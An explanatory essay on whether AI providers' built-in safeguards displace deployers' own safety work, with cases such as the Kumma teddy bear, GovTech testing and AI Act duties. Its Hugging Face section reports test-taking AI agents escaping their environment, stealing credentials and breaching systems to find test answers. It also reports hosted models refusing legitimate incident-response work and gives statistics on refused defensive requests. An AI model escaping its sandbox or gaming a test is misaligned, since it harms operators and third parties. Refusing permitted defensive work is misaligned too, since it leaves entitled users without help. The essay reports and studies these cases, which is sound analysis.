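A shortage of money or staff would limit a deployer's safety work whatever the provider did. Poor documentation can be an alternative explanation to displacement, but it can also cause displacement. A developer who can't find out which attacks a provider tested may assume that the provider tested them all and cut protections that the product still needs, as the appointment-booking firm did in the earlier example.

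To separate these explanations, researchers would have to record how well protected each developer's model was. Gao and colleagues did not, but they recruited most of their interviewees from Hugging Face, where people usually download a model and run it themselves, without a provider's hosted filters or account monitoring. If few of these developers checked a model's risks before choosing it, strong built-in safeguards can't be the whole reason for weak safety practices. This evidence is modest, since some interviewees also used hosted models and downloaded models usually keep their safety training.

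### A teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o

The case of one toymaker shows in more detail how a deployer behaves when its protections fail. FoloToy, a Singapore company, sold a talking teddy bear called Kumma for $99. In November 2025, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), an American consumer group, published its tests of the bear in *Toyland Report 2025*. PIRG had bought four AI toys but could fully test only three, because the fourth would not stay connected to the internet.

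Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the customer chose another model on a website. On GPT-4o, it told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. In short conversations about sex or drugs, it usually gave a little information and then changed the subject. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, it described sexual practices in detail and brought up ones the researchers had not mentioned.

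OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so toymakers had reason to add protection against this. The Miko 3 robot, which PIRG also tested, normally remembered nothing from one question to the next. This made it less engaging, but also made its conversations unlikely to drift towards sex. The third toy, Curio's stuffed rocket, kept to clear limits even in long conversations.

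Kumma gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match while running on Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, rather than on GPT-4o. News reports tended not to distinguish between the two models' answers. For example, OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) mentions advice on igniting matches when it reports OpenAI's response.

OpenAI responded by cutting off the toymaker. CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025) dates PIRG's statement about the suspension to 14 November. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* reports OpenAI as saying that its ban on exploiting, endangering or sexualising minors applies to every developer who uses its API, and that it monitors and enforces the ban. OpenAI had also told PIRG that it gives developers some tools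 for detecting harmful content. PIRG could not establish whether toymakers are required to use those tools or whether they actually use them.

FoloToy told PIRG that it had stopped selling all its products and begun a company-wide safety audit. About a week later it put its Kumma teddy bear back on sale and said it had finished testing and upgraded its content filters, according to Fox News' *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare*. In *Building AI Toys for Families*, FoloToy says it strengthened its rules on age-appropriate content, narrowed the topics the toy will discuss and enforced both through its own cloud service, where customers can't change them. PIRG then tested the bear again and found it "better behaved".

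It is less clear which model the bear used. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that FoloToy's website named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The technology news site Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the models customers could choose, which suggests OpenAI had already lifted the suspension. Both reports could be right, since the bear had offered a choice of models from the start.

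### Why the bear had weak protections

FoloToy may have relied on GPT-4o to behave well with children. If the company tried the bear for only a few minutes, it would have heard the bear dodge most awkward questions and could have concluded that the model's training was enough. If so, the built-in safeguard hid the need for limits on long conversations, much as overlapping defences hid one another's failures in Rasmussen's account of industrial accidents.

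The choice of models counts somewhat against that reading. A deployer that carefully adjusted its own protection to the model would add more when a customer switched to a less cautious one. When PIRG's researchers switched Kumma to Mistral Large, the bear explained how to strike a match. This suggests that the company paid little attention to what any of its models would do, although it is a single answer and nobody has shown that Mistral Large is generally less cautious than GPT-4o.

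Neglect would explain this more simply. A toymaker that expects no lawsuit saves money by skipping the tests, and a child who burns her hand bears the harm. But Curio's rocket had much stronger protections, even though it probably used an OpenAI model too, since Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data. Two companies with access to similar built-in safeguards made very different efforts of their own. PIRG's tests show how well each toy behaved in November 2025, but not what either company would have done if OpenAI's models had come with no safety training.

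FoloToy added controls within weeks of losing its access to OpenAI's models, which might also show that a provider can create safety capacity by punishing a deployer that lacks it. But the suspension came at nearly the same time as PIRG's report, the worldwide publicity and the halt in sales, so its effect is hard to isolate. FoloToy describes the halt as its own choice and doesn't mention the suspension. It could also turn to other suppliers, and a company that can replace a model within two weeks has less to fear from a provider than from bad publicity among parents.

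It is hard to tell why Kumma's behavior improved. The toy offered different models when it went back on sale, so it might have behaved better because of FoloToy's new rules or because a newer model handled long conversations better. The National (2025) reports PIRG's statement that FoloToy changed the toy after its audit, which supports the claim about effort but doesn't show that the company gained safety capacity. A firm can tighten its rules in a week without employing anyone who could find the next weakness before a consumer group does.

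Having guardrails is a poor measure of a deployer's safety capacity. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews media for families, tested AI toys that all had protections around sensitive topics. It judged 27% of their replies unsuitable for children, including some about self-harm and drugs.

### How providers check toymakers

PIRG next looked at how easily a toymaker can obtain an AI model. Providers bar young children from their own chatbots but let other companies build children's products on the same models if they add suitable safeguards. *AI chatbots aren't for kids* (2026), a blog's copy of a PIRG email, argues that this arrangement fails because providers do almost nothing to check whether a developer can be trusted to add the safeguards.

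When PIRG signed up as a developer as a test, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, according to Futurism, while Anthropic asked how the testers meant to use its models. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that PIRG also found more than two dozen toys whose online advertisements claimed they used a leading AI model. Some of those claims may be false, since a seller can advertise a model that the toy doesn't use.

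A light check at sign-up would matter less if providers monitored deployers closely afterwards, but they can't supervise a deployer they can't identify. Ars Technica asked OpenAI about Alilo, another toymaker, for its article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI replied that it was investigating, had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API traffic from the company's domain. Alilo might have reached an OpenAI model through an intermediary or might not have used an OpenAI model at all, but either way OpenAI had no account in Alilo's name to suspend.

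AI providers have assigned much of the work of making toys safe to toymakers without finding out whether they can do it. OpenAI told toymakers to keep minors safe but, according to PIRG's evidence, did not ask how they would. This problem differs from the displacement of deployers' own safety work, because OpenAI did not lead toymakers to expect that GPT-4o would be safe for a five-year-old.

### A government agency that tests its own chatbots

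GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, took the deployer's role much more seriously. *Measuring What Matters* describes how its staff tested two public chatbots before release. They first listed the harms that particularly concern a government: offensive content, unqualified advice on subjects such as law and medicine, and political statements that could make the public service appear biased.

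They then wrote 1,600 simple prompts designed to provoke those harms and used known attack techniques to create another 33,600 from them. They sent the prompts to the finished chatbots, with their instructions and filters, rather than to the underlying models. GovTech cites research in which small changes to a model's instructions, or letting it look up documents, made it less safe. A provider's tests of the model alone would miss such effects.

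Someone also has to decide which replies count as failures. GovTech gives the example of a refund chatbot that receives a message about self-harm. A kind and harmless reply would pass a general safety filter, but the organisation may want the chatbot to avoid such conversations altogether. GovTech therefore used another language model to assess whether each chatbot had refused when it should have, and recommends checking such judgements against human ratings.

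GovTech reports that its teams found problems in testing early enough to fix them before launch. It then built two shared tools, Litmus for testing applications and Sentinel for adding guardrails, so that other teams would not have to start from scratch. This is capacity in the full sense, because the prompts, procedures and tools remain when an engineer leaves. The shared tools could cause some displacement inside the agency if product teams stop thinking about safety because they rely on Litmus, but GovTech as a whole would still employ people who know how the tests work.

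GovTech shows that a deployer can build on other people's models and still develop its own safety skills. But it had unusually good reasons to develop them, because a chatbot that gave political opinions would embarrass the government and because it could spread the cost of its tools over many products. Neither reason applies to the kitchenware shop. This account also comes from GovTech itself, and a deployer that builds a testing programme is far more likely to publish a paper about it than one that cancels its programme.

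### A study that could identify displacement

None of this evidence compares similar deployers with strong and weak built-in safeguards. Google turned off its adjustable filters by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, and researchers could see whether deployers then added their own. But they could not isolate the effect of the filter change, because the models' training changed at the same time. Deployers also chose when to move to the newer models, and those that moved early were probably different from the rest.

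A provider could run a better test by introducing a new default filter in stages. If 500 deployers agreed to take part, the provider could give the filter to 250 of them, chosen at random, in January and to the rest a year later. Both groups would use the same model throughout, and researchers would record how many hours a month each deployer spends on its own safeguards.

With invented figures, the average might fall from 20 hours to 14 in the early group and from 20 to 19 in the late group. The late group's fall of one hour reflects whatever else happened that year, such as tighter budgets. The filter's own effect is the difference between the two changes:

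(14 − 20) − (19 − 20) = −5 hours a month.

A trial would need many deployers because their hours would vary for many unrelated reasons. If the change in monthly hours has a standard deviation of 20 across deployers, a trial with 250 in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of five hours at the usual 5% significance level. A trial with 16 deployers would almost certainly fail to detect it.

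If deployers spent fewer hours on safety after the filter was introduced, that would show that it had replaced some of their own work, but not that risk had risen. To measure risk, each deployer could save a copy of its product from before the filter was introduced. Researchers would then send the same 100 attacks to three versions of the product.

| Version of the product | Attacks that succeed |
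|---|---|
| No new filter, deployer's old safeguards | 40 |
| New filter, deployer's old safeguards | 12 |
| New filter, deployer's current safeguards | 19 |

The filter could have prevented 28 successful attacks but prevented only 21 because the deployer cut back its own safeguards, so the offset is 25%. Customers are still much safer than before. The attacks counted would have to include some that the filter was never meant to stop, such as false claims about broken kettles, because a deployer may drop a safeguard that had several uses.

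After a year, researchers could also measure skill by having staff in both groups diagnose an attack. A year may be too short for skills to fade, but a longer trial would leave the late group's customers without a useful protection for longer. The provider should therefore keep its filters for severe harms on for everyone and run the trial with a filter whose benefit is uncertain.

To help explain any cutback, the provider could tell half of the early group exactly which attacks the filter misses. If those deployers cut back less than the rest of the group, overconfidence accounts for part of the displacement. The trial should also include companies that sign up during it. They have no safeguards to cut, so displacement among them would appear as protections they never build.

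The provider should not tell the late group when it will get the filter. Deployers that expect the filter soon may postpone their own safety work, which would make the two groups look alike even if the filter was reducing deployers' effort in both.

Getting the data may be harder than designing the trial. A provider can see the requests a deployer sends, but not its staff, its tests or the limits on its tools. Deployers rarely volunteer this information. In Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*, 67 organisations and 42 individuals complain that toymakers disclose too little about their models, testing and guardrails. Companies that agree to share such records probably take safety more seriously than most, so they have more safety work to cut. A trial of volunteers would tend to overstate displacement among all deployers.

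## Built-in safeguards that block deployers' own defensive work

The kitchenware shop needs 50 hostile emails to test whether a new model resists planted instructions. Writing convincing ones takes some skill, so the owner might ask the model to write them. The model may refuse, because a fraudster would make the same request. If she then gives up on the test, the shop is less protected, even though she is just as worried about fraud and would lose just as much money to it.

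A refusal like this one makes a deployer's own care more expensive, whereas displacement happens because a built-in safeguard makes that care less worthwhile. The appointment-booking firm that bore half the damage kept the chance of a leak at c/(sL), or 1%, even when the provider improved the model. Suppose the better model also refuses some of the firm's security work, so that staff have to do it by hand and c, the price of a unit of the firm's own protection, rises from $5,000 to $6,000. As long as the firm still buys some protection of its own, the chance of a leak rises to 1.2%. Patients are then worse off than before the model improved, even though the firm bears the same share of the loss.

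### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, which runs a repository of AI models. OpenAI models taking an internal test of hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the test's answers. Over several days, they stole credentials and spread through several of Hugging Face's internal computer clusters.

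Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose models had attacked it. The company's AI tools had helped detect the break-in by separating real warning signs from routine noise. Staff then wanted AI agents to work through a log of more than 17,000 events to establish what the attacker had done, which credentials it had touched and which actions were decoys.

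Hugging Face's staff first tried leading models hosted by commercial providers. The analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack commands and exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours rather than the days such work usually takes. The switch also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials referenced in it, inside the company.

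Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. It says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it passed its feedback to the providers.

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). It identified the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" when asked to help investigate, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face had first guessed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The attacking models were OpenAI's, and they had reduced cyber refusals because OpenAI was trying to measure the most they could do (OpenAI, 2026).

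The known losses were small for such a deep intrusion. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes an account saying that the attacker reached only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test, and read some operational records about search queries. Hugging Face also had to replace credentials and rebuild machines.

The refusals probably didn't make any of this worse. They affected the reconstruction of the attack, which staff based on a log of nearly all of the attacker's roughly 17,600 actions, so the attack was probably almost over by then. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026), a commentary from a security vendor's research group, says switching models delayed the response but doesn't say by how long. The same delay could do much more harm if an attacker were still copying data.

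### How often models refuse defenders

Hugging Face is only one company, and the other reports are less detailed. In *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, a writer for the newsletter The Batch says his team recently had its "own version" of the experience. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often this happens. It examines 2,390 requests that students made to AI models during an American cyber defence competition. The students had the organisers' permission to defend live systems against professional attackers, so every refusal was a mistake in that the student was entitled to help.

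The models refused 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 19.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 6.6% for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3. It also varied greatly with the task:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

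The last figure is surprising, because the hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse a log. The likely explanation is that its log was full of working attack code, while most of what the students pasted in was probably harmless. If so, a safeguard may allow a type of work under normal conditions but block it during a serious attack.

Models refused 30.5% of requests containing typical attackers' vocabulary and 11.2% of the rest, a difference that Campbell and colleagues emphasise. But those percentages imply that only about one request in twenty contained such words, and that such requests account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. The researchers' further analysis also suggests that the models reacted more to a request's general meaning than to particular words. Defensive work resembles an attack in substance, so the problem would remain even if providers removed every crude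 word filter.

According to the paper, the 12.2% figure includes vague answers that avoided useful detail, but *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes it as the rate of outright refusals and says vague answers are additional. All three models date from 2024. Current models are far better at hacking, and providers have rebuilt the safeguards around them, so today's rate could be higher or lower.

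Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of other requests. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat such statements as a warning sign, because attackers often make them falsely. A model cannot check the claim from the conversation alone.

### Why providers refuse, and what verification changes

Security questions pose the same dilemma as Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email example. An explanation of how malware hides itself helps defenders remove it and criminals improve it, so a provider that answers everyone will help some criminals.

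Providers also face pressure both to loosen safeguards and to tighten them. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, as saying that the guardrails in this case "actually impaired defensive security". A month earlier, the administration had used export controls to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that someone had found a way around Fable's cyber safeguards.

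Verified-access programmes try to distinguish defenders from attackers by checking who is asking. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people ask a model to explain a piece of attack code, and 10 of them are attackers. If the provider can't tell them apart, refusing everyone is justified only if helping one attacker does at least 99 times as much harm as turning away one defender. If the provider verifies 800 of the defenders and mistakenly verifies one attacker, 190 defenders and 9 attackers remain unverified. Refusing everyone in that group is justified if helping an attacker does at least about 21 times as much harm as turning away a defender.

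Verification helps the 800, but it also strengthens the case for refusing the other 190, because attackers make up a larger share of the users who remain unverified. If small firms are less likely to apply for verification, they will make up much of the 190.

### Who qualifies

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the programme in February. In April, its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) described plans to expand the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. OpenAI also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses legitimate security work less often than the standard version and can help analyse software without its source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI added Hugging Face to the programme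 only after the break-in, and has urged other defenders to apply.

Anthropic already had its own free programme in July. It described the programme as covering Opus and Sonnet, so membership might have helped Hugging Face with Opus but apparently not with Fable. In October, Anthropic replaced the single level of access with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
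|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking for vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that look for weaknesses | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

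The work that Hugging Face needed to do now falls under Defense Access, a tier for security teams, other employees who regularly do security work, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and independent researchers. Applicants need a paid plan and must prove their identity. Organisations must also give their registration details and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication, which Snowflake's customers had left off, and replace their access keys at least every seven days. The rules become stricter in December. By default, Anthropic keeps data from members' use to look for misuse.

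Ordinary users can still have a model review their code, fix known flaws and sort security alerts. But Anthropic warns that its safeguards may interrupt malware analysis and exploit testing. The company may also turn organisations away because of the country they operate in, or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

A deployer could pass the Defense Access checks quickly, but probably not quickly enough during an attack. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four and a half days, and on most products an administrator must still switch the access on after approval. Verified access, like the open-weight model that Hugging Face recommends, is best arranged beforehand.

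Approval doesn't end wrongful refusals either. Anthropic says that members may still find allowed work blocked while it refines its safeguards. In September, Anthropic (2026) wrote to an approved applicant explaining how to report such mistakes for its team to review. Approval also doesn't make a firm competent, and Nik Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control* that being admitted by a vendor doesn't prove an organisation is ready to use such a model. The shop's owner could pass an identity check and still not know what to do with a list of weaknesses in her refund tool.

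### Who can build the missing capacity

Because of the refusals, Hugging Face lost a tool during an emergency and went on to prove that it could manage without it. Its staff now know how to run such an investigation on their own machines, and other companies can learn from its account. A deployer notices a refusal immediately, unlike a silent safeguard, so it can find the gap before an emergency if it tries the work in advance. Hugging Face says it hadn't anticipated the problem.

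Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a company under attack can't rely on tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that get its account flagged. He has a commercial interest in open models, but his point about accounts is worth taking seriously. A provider that monitors accounts could mistake an investigator who asks a model to explain thousands of attack commands for an attacker. If the company's product runs on the same account, a suspension could take the product offline during the attack.

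Few deployers could have done what Hugging Face did. Its business includes hosting open-weight models, so it already had the hardware and the experts. Cisco Talos says that suitable hardware can take months to buy and is expensive upfront, and that most security teams have nobody trained to run it. Cisco sells security products and may gain from customers' alarm, but its description of these obstacles is plausible.

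A large bank might respond to a refusal by building a small team, which would make it less dependent on its provider. A shop with four employees has the same reason to build a team but cannot afford one. It may not fit Defense Access either, since nobody there regularly does security work. The shop could write its 50 test emails by hand or pay a consultant, but it may well do neither. The safeguard could therefore widen the gap in safety capacity between large and small deployers.

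In a survey, the shop that gave up on its test would look just like one that relied too heavily on its provider, because both use a well-protected model and do little testing. Yet telling the first shop what the safeguard misses would not help, because it already wanted to run the test. The randomised trial of a default filter described earlier could have the same problem if the filter also blocked security work. Providers could help researchers distinguish the two cases by recording how often each deployer's defensive requests were refused and whether the deployer later found another way to do the work.

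## Conditions under which displacement does not occur

The shop owner who gave up on her test wanted to protect the shop but found testing too hard. Other owners will find it easy but stop once the model improves, and some will keep testing. Injury researchers have tried to predict when people take less care because something else protects them, and much of what they suggest also applies to companies.

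### Hedlund's four factors

In *Risky Business*, a lecture published in 2000, James Hedlund surveyed the theory and evidence on risk compensation. He concluded that people compensate for some safety measures and not for others, depending on four factors: visibility, effect, motivation and control. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) explains how each factor applies to road users.

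People are unlikely to compensate for a safety measure they don't notice. A deployer notices a built-in safeguard if the provider announces it or if staff see it blocking messages. Better model training is harder to see, but a manager can still notice its results. After a year without fraud, she may cut the security budget without knowing why there was none. Keeping a safeguard invisible therefore does less to preserve a deployer's own safety effort than a driver's.

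To cause displacement, a measure must also affect the person, by making the task easier, changing her attitude or making her feel safer. *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* suggests that people who routinely wear a helmet feel safer and ride faster with one on, while cyclists who were not used to helmets felt no safer and kept to the same speed. If deployers are similar, a survey in the first months after a provider adds a safeguard could miss a later response. Some safeguards may never have such an effect. For example, a filter for weapons instructions does not change the kitchenware shop's work or worries.

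Motivation is what someone gains by changing her behavior, such as a quicker journey. Companies nearly always have a motive to cut back on safety work, because it costs money and takes staff away from other jobs. The exceptions are companies that would lose more from an incident than they could save.

Control refers to how much freedom people have to change their behavior. Drivers have a good deal of freedom because police seldom enforce traffic laws rigorously. Hedlund observed that some ice hockey and American football players responded to protective equipment by playing more violently, which in some cases led to tighter rules. Most deployers have at least as much freedom as drivers, since nobody inspects their filters or tests, though a bank has much less.

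Hedlund advised choosing safety measures that score low on at least one factor. Motivation is high at most companies, so a provider or regulator that wants to prevent displacement has to lower at least one of the other three. The factors predict whether people will adapt but not by how much. Masliah (2018) concludes in *Risk Compensation* that adaptation tends to shrink the benefit of a road-safety measure but generally does not eliminate it.

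### Deployers with nothing to cut

Vrolix also describes six factors proposed by Elvik, a road-safety researcher who thought the existing theories were too vague to test. One is that people are more likely to adapt to a measure if they had already adapted to the danger it removes. For example, drivers who slowed down for a narrow road will speed up when engineers widen it, but those who never slowed down have no caution to give up.

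Built-in safeguards can't displace a protection that the deployer never had. For example, a deployer that never guarded against instructions planted in the text its model reads has no defense to cut back when it adopts a safer model. The best evidence comes from the analogous case of levees, where 92% of homes had no flood insurance to drop. No comparable figure exists for AI deployers.

This condition can stop holding once a start-up grows large enough that it would have hired its first security engineer if it did not have the provider's protection. A provider checking whether its safeguards displace deployers' own safety capacity should therefore look first at growing deployers.

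### Protections that do different jobs

The shop has no financial reason to stop checking claims against the courier's photograph when the model gets better at resisting planted instructions. Support for this condition is mostly theoretical, as in Tsoy's model with several safety properties. Many of Snowflake's customers left the login check off although nothing on the platform replaced it, which shows how misleading the theory can be.

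The condition fails when a deployer wrongly believes that the model does both jobs, or when a single safeguard does both, as the shop's refund reviewer did. A deployer can reduce the second risk by listing everything a safeguard catches before deciding whether to remove it.

### Tools that the deployer runs

Some built-in protections make a deployer's own safety work easier instead of doing it for them. OpenAI's free moderation service is one example, and a log that let a small firm trace an attack in an hour would be another.

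The appointment-booking firm, which held the chance of a leak at c/(sL), aims for a lower chance when protection becomes cheaper. If a provider's tool cuts the cost of each unit of the firm's own protection from $5,000 to $4,000, the firm aims for a 0.8% chance of a leak instead of 1%. It buys about 2.5 units instead of 2.3, and its bill falls from roughly $11,500 to $10,100. A survey of budgets would show a cut in spending, although the firm is protecting its patients better. Researchers who want to measure displacement should therefore measure how much protection deployers have as well as how much they spend.

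A safety tool may end up with nobody at the deployer operating it, for example if the provider switches it on for everyone and the alerts go to an unread inbox. It can then displace the deployer's own safety effort, like any other built-in safeguard.

Choosing a protection may also encourage other precautions. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe delivery drivers at one store who helped set a goal of stopping completely at intersections at least 80% of the time. Managers at another store assigned their drivers the same goal. Both groups met it, but only the drivers who had helped set it also began using their turn signals and seat belts more. Because the comparison included only one store of each kind, something else about the stores could explain the difference.

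Garza and colleagues also cite a study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, in which people who chose to wear masks outdoors kept a greater distance from others. Cautious people were probably more likely to do both. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* tests how people respond when someone else wears the mask. People came closer to the wearer, but the paper concludes that this cancelled at most part of the mask's benefit.

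The other person's mask is like a provider's safeguard, and one's own mask is like a protection the deployer has chosen. On this thin evidence, a provider might do better to ask deployers to set their own level of filtering than to impose one. But a deployer that never set a level would then have no filter, and for a small firm that risk probably outweighs any gain in diligence.

### Rules that set a minimum

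A legal minimum limits how far a deployer can reduce its safety effort, even if it would prefer to do less. This is the clearest example of Hedlund's control factor. The best evidence comes from banking, where deposit insurance increased risk-taking less in countries whose supervisors had the power to intervene early. A requirement to keep flood insurance may also explain why the number of policies rose after federal disaster payouts.

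A rule's effect depends partly on what it measures. A deployer can meet a requirement to have a filter by buying one, without learning anything. Britain's intelligent customer rule for nuclear sites requires licensees to have staff who can judge a contractor's work, so it protects skill as well as effort.

Minimum requirements tend to become targets, as when insured American banks in the 1910s kept their capital close to the lowest permitted ratio. A weak minimum that applies only to deployers can also lead the provider to do less. A deployer can satisfy an auditor with documents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, reviewed the first year of risk assessments under the country's online safety law and found that many platforms had left out important information about governance and had not clearly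 identified who was responsible for the assessment.

### When effort falls and customers are no worse off

The conditions so far keep deployers doing their own safety work, or at least limit how much they cut back. Customers can still be well protected when deployers do cut back. The simplest case is a built-in safeguard that is better than the one it replaced, as when the provider's 90% filter replaced the shop's 60% one. This comparison has to include every kind of harm the old filter stopped, and it doesn't account for any skill the deployer loses.

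A deployer that bears the whole loss may also cut back, but only when the saving is worth more than the protection. The firm that cancelled its $10,000 monitoring service did so because it bore only half of the damage the service would have prevented. If it had borne more than about 52%, it would have kept the service, and the chance of a leak would have fallen from about 1.4% to 0.3%. When a firm can buy protection in small units, it lets the risk return to its old level and keeps the saving even if it bears the whole loss, but outsiders then bear none of the loss.

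The best evidence that deployers maintain their own safety capacity when they bear part of the losses comes from the opposite case, American deposit insurance funds. Once depositors no longer expected to lose money, they stopped steering it away from risky banks. The condition is not met when a deployer could go bankrupt before paying for the harm, or when nobody can trace the harm to the deployer.

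A deployer that knows exactly what a safeguard misses won't drop a protection it still needs. In Klebelsberg's model, which Vrolix describes, roads become safer when actual safety improves more than people's feeling of safety does, and more dangerous when the reverse happens. Viscusi and Cavallo's experiment with cigarette lighters suggests that people can have accurate beliefs about a safeguard's gaps.

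Even with accurate information, a deployer may deliberately cut its own safety work, since a cautious deployer that learns a safeguard is better than it had assumed will do less. The effect of a warning can also wear off. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, deaths and injuries fell sharply, which supporters of risk compensation attribute to drivers taking extra care. Within about a year, accident rates had returned to their previous level. By then drivers were also more familiar with the new arrangement and no longer needed some of the extra care, whereas a deployer that forgot about a gap in its model's training would still need to guard against it.

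### What the law requires of deployers

Law can change who pays for a failure, what a deployer knows about its model and the minimum it must do. The European Union's AI Act addresses the last two. In the Act, "deployer" means only an organisation that uses an AI system. A company that builds an AI system on someone else's model is a "downstream provider", and a shop that builds its own assistant could be both.

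Deployers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as credit scoring, have five main duties. They must follow the developer's instructions, maintain competent human oversight, ensure the quality of their input data, monitor the system and keep logs, and suspend it if risks emerge. Reed and colleagues regard most of these as duties of care, which a deployer meets by having suitable procedures, but they regard the duty to suspend as absolute. A provider cannot supply human oversight, logs of the deployer's own system or the decision to switch it off, so a stronger model would not release the deployer from these duties.

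These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Even then, most deployers will have little to do under them, because systems such as an assistant that handles refunds for a retailer are unlikely to count as high-risk.

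Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document how they trained and tested a model and give information to companies that build on it. Providers of models that pose systemic risks must also evaluate those models, develop safeguards against misuse and report serious incidents. The information companies receive will be general. Reed and colleagues point out that a provider has to document known biases in its training data but cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

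For more than a year, the Act will place safety duties on the largest providers and hardly any on the companies that use their models. This sequence avoids the danger of setting a weak minimum standard for deployers alone. It also leaves deployers free to cut back their own safety work while built-in safeguards improve. Researchers could therefore learn a good deal by recording what deployers that will later face high-risk duties do now and comparing it with what they do once those duties begin.

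Liability law already puts some of the loss on deployers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal disagreed, found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

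The decision does little to settle the question of incentives. If a safety engineer costs C$100,000 a year, her work would have to prevent about 123 awards of this size a year to pay for itself, and few passengers will bring a case over a few hundred dollars. The decision matters more as a warning to companies whose chatbots could make costlier mistakes.

Data protection authorities have taken a similar position. According to Reed and colleagues, a system used by the Dutch tax authority wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected of fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch regulator rejected this defence. In theory, European data protection law makes an organisation responsible for achieving certain outcomes, whatever the reason for a failure. In practice, regulators who publish guidance are often more lenient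 with firms that followed it, and Reed and colleagues think the real standard is closer to due diligence.

Banks have the most demanding rules. British financial firms must achieve outcomes set by their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, and some senior staff are personally responsible for them. *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), published by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Before relying on a bought-in model, such a bank should satisfy itself that the seller has validated the model to the bank's own standards, then check how it performs in the bank's own use. This comes close to making the bank an intelligent customer. A bank can test how a language model performs in its own use, but will struggle to confirm that the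 model was validated to its standards if the provider won't disclose how it trained the model.

Reed and colleagues consider it a general problem that a company using AI can be liable for risks it cannot see or control, because its suppliers keep information confidential, don't know about the risk themselves, or create it only in combination. They would keep the company mainly responsible but give suppliers a share of the responsibility. Microsoft funded the research, although a proposal to regulate suppliers more closely is hardly in its interest. Britain may soon move partly in that direction, since Reed and colleagues report that the government should designate major AI providers as critical suppliers to the financial sector by the end of 2026.

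Liability can backfire by discouraging firms from monitoring their AI systems. A firm that monitors thoroughly creates evidence that it knew about a problem, while one that barely monitors can plausibly claim ignorance. If a regulator punishes knowledge more than neglect, firms will prefer not to know, and their safety capacity will shrink for reasons unrelated to built-in safeguards. A regulator could avoid this by treating failure to monitor as seriously as failure to fix a known problem, or by being lenient with firms that report their own mistakes.

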